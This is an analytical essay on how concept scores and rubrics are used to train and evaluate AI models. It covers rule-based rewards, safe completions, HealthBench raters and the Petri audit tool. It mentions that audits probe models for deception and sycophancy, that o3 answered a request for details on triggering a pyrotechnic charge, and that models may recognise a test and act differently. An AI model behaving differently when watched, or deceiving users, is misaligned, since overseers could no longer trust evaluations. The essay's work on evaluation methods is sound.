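OpenAI published the concepts, the rater's prompts, example data and code for fitting the weights. These materials are still not enough to fully explain a reward, partly because the scores are soft and can leak information that the concepts' names do not describe. The weighted sum of the scores is also only part of the reward. The rest comes from a helpfulness model, which is an opaque network.

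The software chooses the weights to correct the helpfulness model's rankings, so a small weight on "judgmental" may mean only that the helpfulness model already ranked judgmental replies low. The weights could therefore be a badly misleading guide to what OpenAI values.

The sum includes the separate concepts and the probabilities of five classes, such as "ideal" and "disallowed". The system calculates these probabilities by multiplying the scores of the relevant concepts and adjusting the results to add up to one. Correcting the "apology" score therefore changes both its own term and the class terms, by amounts that depend on the other scores.

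A reviewer would also have to check which rule the system applied. People agreed with the automatic classifier on 85% of the requests it marked to be answered, 90% of those it marked for a brief refusal, and 96% of those it marked for an empathetic refusal. When the classifier is wrong, the system may reward the wrong behaviour even if the rater scores every concept correctly.

Some of this opacity may be removable with little loss in performance. In one experiment, the researchers dropped the helpfulness score on safety-related prompts and used the rule alone. F1 fell from 94.1 to 92.7, a drop not much larger than the uncertainty in the figures, and needless refusals rose slightly. The helpfulness model still scored all other prompts.

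### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

OpenAI used an early form of the method before it published the paper. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), a GPT-4 classifier used a rubric to sort replies during training. The model being trained received extra reward for refusing requests known to be harmful and for not refusing requests known to be safe. OpenAI also chose the weights to overcome unwanted preferences in the reward model.

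OpenAI states in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that it has used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, and plans to use them in later models. It also warns that moving safety checks from people to AI can reduce human oversight. Lilian Weng, one of the paper's authors, told VentureBeat that the method had changed greatly since GPT-4. These statements show that OpenAI used concept scores in real products, but not which concepts or weights shaped a particular model. The policy printed in the paper is a simplified example, and Mu and colleagues note that it does not reflect any real content policy.

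OpenAI later changed its approach to refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method used for GPT-5, which builds on "deliberative alignment". That earlier technique, used for o1 and o3, teaches a model to reason about a written safety policy before it replies. In the GPT-5 method, one reward model scores how well a reply complies with the policy, and another scores how helpful it is. Both scores are between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product.

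When the two scores are multiplied, a reply rated 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety gets 0.09. An average would give it 0.5, so multiplying prevents helpfulness from making up for a serious violation. The formula is easy to read, but its two inputs are very broad. A reviewer learns less from a safety score of 0.1 than from separate answers on "disallowed content" and "judgmental", although the reviewer can still compare the reply with the written policy.

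The reason for the change also shows a weakness in the earlier list of concepts. Yuan and colleagues give two versions of a request for the same electrical details, which are needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge remotely. The model o3 fully answered the more technical version and refused the more openly suspicious one. A rule that first decides whether to refuse or answer has no good category for a reply that gives general safety advice but leaves out the dangerous details.

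### Insurance claims

Insurers have a legal reason to care about named concepts, because they may have to base decisions about fault on facts such as who ran a red light, and not on a driver's nationality. Kenny and Shah (2024), in *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability*, built a model for this purpose with data from a global insurance company. It reads a description of a car accident and decides whether the insured driver was liable, partly liable or not liable.

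The model uses eight concepts, four about each driver, such as "the insured vehicle is liable" and "the other vehicle took no defensive action". To score a concept, it compares each sentence with the average of the sentences that people labelled with that concept, and the closest match gives the score. An expert decided whether each concept counts for or against each verdict. Training could change how much a concept counts, but not whether it counts for or against a verdict.

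Accuracy fell from 68.7% for the original black box to 60.8%. On a public set of beer reviews, it fell from 84.2% to 77.4%. The average loss was 7.34 points, which is surprising because some of the concepts nearly restate the verdict. A comparison with other versions of the model suggests where the loss comes from. In the table, "concept found" is how often the right concept scored highest for a sentence that people had labelled.

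| Model | Insurance: accuracy | Insurance: concept found | Beer: accuracy | Beer: concept found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 68.7% | – | 84.2% | – |
| Separate sentences, no human concepts | 63.3% | 7.3% | 80.1% | 8.8% |
| Separate sentences, human concepts | 60.8% | 45.9% | 77.4% | 44.3% |
| Sentences in context, human concepts (most accurate version) | 66.3% | 19.8% | 85.1% | 20.4% |

More than half of the loss on each dataset already appeared in the model that read sentences separately and used no human concepts. Adding the human concepts and the expert's signs lost about another 2.6 points. Reading each sentence in context recovered most or all of the accuracy, but the model then found the right concept only about a fifth of the time. Those scores would be of little use to a reviewer, because they evidently reflected much more than the concepts they were named for. The 7.34-point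 loss therefore applies to a design that kept the scores closer to their meanings, and is not a general estimate for concept rules. The underlying model was BERT, from 2018, so a current language model might lose less.

The labels were also uncertain. Two labelling firms marked exactly the same words for the same concept only 2.65% of the time. When Kenny and Shah also counted cases in which one firm's passage contained the other's, agreement rose to 61.2%. They treat this as a ceiling and conclude that the model, at 45.9%, reached 75% of it. But the 45.9% and 61.2% figures are not directly comparable, because the firms had to decide which concepts were present and where, while the model only had to rank eight concepts for an already marked sentence.

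### Eight adjusters and a circular test

Kenny and Shah then had eight of the insurer's claims adjusters each classify eight real statements, four with the model's help and four without. The help consisted of the model's verdict and its most important sentence. The adjusters averaged 110 seconds per statement with help and 123 seconds without.

Kenny and Shah report a statistically significant result, but it does not show that the model saved time. They split the adjusters into the five who were faster with help and the three who were slower, then tested whether the two groups differed. The groups were bound to differ because the researchers had sorted people by whether they sped up.

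The same thing would happen if the help had no effect. People's times vary from one statement to the next, so by chance some would be faster with help and others slower. If the changes were normally distributed around zero, splitting eight people this way would typically give a t statistic of about 3.6 or a little more, close to the 3.59 that Kenny and Shah report.

A proper test would check whether the average change across all eight people differs from zero. A rougher test is to count how many sped up. If each person were equally likely to speed up or slow down, at least five of the eight would speed up 36% of the time (93 of 256 outcomes). The 13-second difference could therefore reflect either a real benefit or chance.

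The pilot also provides little evidence about accuracy. The adjusters made only one mistake in 64 classifications, on a statement they classified with help, so the statements were too easy to show whether a highlighted sentence helps people catch a wrong verdict. Kenny and Shah acknowledge that the sample was small and that they could not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the verdict. Separating the two would require a third condition in which adjusters see only the verdict.

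### HealthBench's rubrics

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses concept scores for evaluation. It contains 5,000 medical conversations, and 262 doctors helped create it. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 48,562 distinct criteria. A rater, originally GPT-4.1, decides whether a reply meets each criterion. Outsiders can read the criteria and run the evaluation themselves, which they cannot do with the rules behind a released chatbot.

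OpenAI also published a check of the rater, GPT-4.1, against doctors. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes 60,896 judgments by 186 doctors on 29,511 cases, each of which pairs a reply with a criterion. GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.709 and agreed with doctors about as often as they agreed with one another (55% to 75% of the time).

The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since they marked 77% of criteria as met, two doctors answering at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time. Their agreement was better than chance, but matching it is a modest standard. Borgohain and Mariathas find that most of the variation is specific to the case, and only 2.4% comes from some doctors being stricter than others. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but no higher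 when the medical evidence was uncertain. Clearer test conversations might therefore reduce disagreement a little, although this lack of clarity explained only about 3% of the variation.

Other raters also pass the check. *MeditronFO* (2026), which presents a system for building medical language models, reports a macro-F1 of 0.698 for Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, against 0.672 for doctors. This doesn't mean that Gemma judges better than a doctor, because the test compares each rater with individual doctors. A rater that usually gives the most common answer can therefore score higher than a doctor who sometimes has a good reason to differ.

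The check covers only 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, not the thousands that were each written for one conversation, and a rater may treat the two kinds differently. Gemma was stricter than GPT-4.1 on the shared criteria and more lenient on the conversation-specific ones, so no single correction makes their scores comparable. Different users of the benchmark also use different raters. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public version of the test, uses GPT-4o mini by default. Like a published threshold, a HealthBench score therefore means little without the rater's name and settings. Even OpenAI, which created the benchmark, revised its HealthBench figures for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 because of a misconfiguration.

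### Errors that the criteria do not cover

A rater can agree with doctors on every listed criterion and still miss a dangerous mistake. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted single medical errors into otherwise unchanged answers, then scored both versions with the same rubric. The 13 kinds of error included wrong doses, missed drug interactions and invented evidence. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of 117 pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

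The most common result was a tie. On HealthBench, the rubrics reached a paired AUC of 0.599, which is the share of pairs in which the original scored higher plus half the share of ties. For example, the AUC would be about this high if 60% of pairs tied and the original scored higher in 30% and lower in 10%. The original scored higher in a majority of pairs for only three of the 13 kinds of error. Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the errors that the rubrics detected worst, although reviewers strongly agreed that these errors mattered.

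Ties were also the most common result when Farrow and colleagues used two other raters, so a better rater would not solve the problem. A criterion such as "recommends paracetamol" is still met when the dose is changed to one a hundred times too high. Doctors cannot list every wrong number in advance, and this same gap in the criteria made medical answers worse in the training experiments.

Criteria that name specific facts help. In a separate test, Farrow and colleagues used rubrics written with information about the correct answer. Removing the criteria that checked specific facts lowered the AUC on hard cases from 0.792 to 0.662 and raised ties from 3.6% to 39%.

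The study also checked each claim in an answer against web searches. On 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored equally, this caught about 78% of the inserted errors. It also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, but nobody had verified which of those claims were wrong. This uncertainty affects the whole study, because the original answers may have contained errors of their own. Inserted errors may also differ from those that models make naturally.

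HealthBench Professional, a newer test with 525 tasks from clinicians' work, did worse on inserted errors, with results close to chance. One likely reason is that its rubrics averaged 2.16 criteria per question in the sample, compared with 11.45 for HealthBench. Its official score does correct for one known weakness by adjusting for the length of the reply (*InclusionMed*, 2026). Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), who created the test, had doctors answer every task with unlimited time and web access. The best system, OpenAI's own ChatGPT for Clinicians, scored higher than the doctors. Its answers met more of the criteria, but because the test did little better than chance on inserted errors, the higher score does not show that they were safer.

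### Audits that score transcripts

Developers also use concept scores to look for bad behaviour before releasing a model. Anthropic launched Petri, an open-source auditing tool, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. People write short scenarios called seeds. An "auditor" model turns each seed into a conversation with the model under test, simulating users and tools, and a rater then scores the transcript on named dimensions. In Petri's first trial, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models to test for behaviour such as deception, sycophancy and encouraging a user's delusions.

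Petri uses the scores mainly to pick out the most worrying transcripts for human review. The rater cites the passages it flagged as concerning, so a reviewer can check a score against the text, as in other forms of concept scoring. But some default dimensions are much vaguer than "contains an apology". One of them, "needs_attention", covers anything that warrants attention for any reason, according to *Scorer*, a page of Petri's documentation. This is closer to an overall impression than to a concept that people can check, so a high score is a reason to read the transcript but doesn't indicate what to look for.

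The code is public, and so are the more than 170 seeds now included in *Inspect Petri*, which Meridian Labs maintains with a team from the UK AI Security Institute. Outsiders can repeat an audit or rescore the same transcripts with a different rater. However, Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* warns that raters are not perfectly calibrated across dimensions and advises comparing runs instead of relying on absolute scores from 1 to 10. A 6 for deception may therefore not be worse than a 4 for sycophancy, and a fixed pass mark would be hard to justify.

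People who read only the flagged transcripts can catch false alarms, but they cannot learn how often the rater missed misconduct. For that, they would also have to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts. Suppose an audit produces 1,000 transcripts, the rater flags 50, and people confirm 40 of them. If 2% of the other 950 also contain serious misconduct, the audit has missed 19 cases, almost a third of the total. A random sample of 100 unflagged transcripts would contain about two of these cases.

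Another way to measure what a rater misses is to plant known failures, as Apollo Research did in its coding sessions. The researchers tested 16 models on 2,904 records and knew where the failures were without asking people to label every record. They still needed a judgment of how severe each failure was, and planted failures may be easier to spot than unexpected ones.

Even a perfect rater can only score the behaviour that an audit brings out. IT Brief New Zealand, reporting on Petri, notes that models may recognise signs of a test and behave differently. An audit could then score every transcript correctly and still mislead readers about how the model acts in ordinary use. Auditors can reduce this problem by making the scenarios more realistic, but not by improving the concepts or weights.
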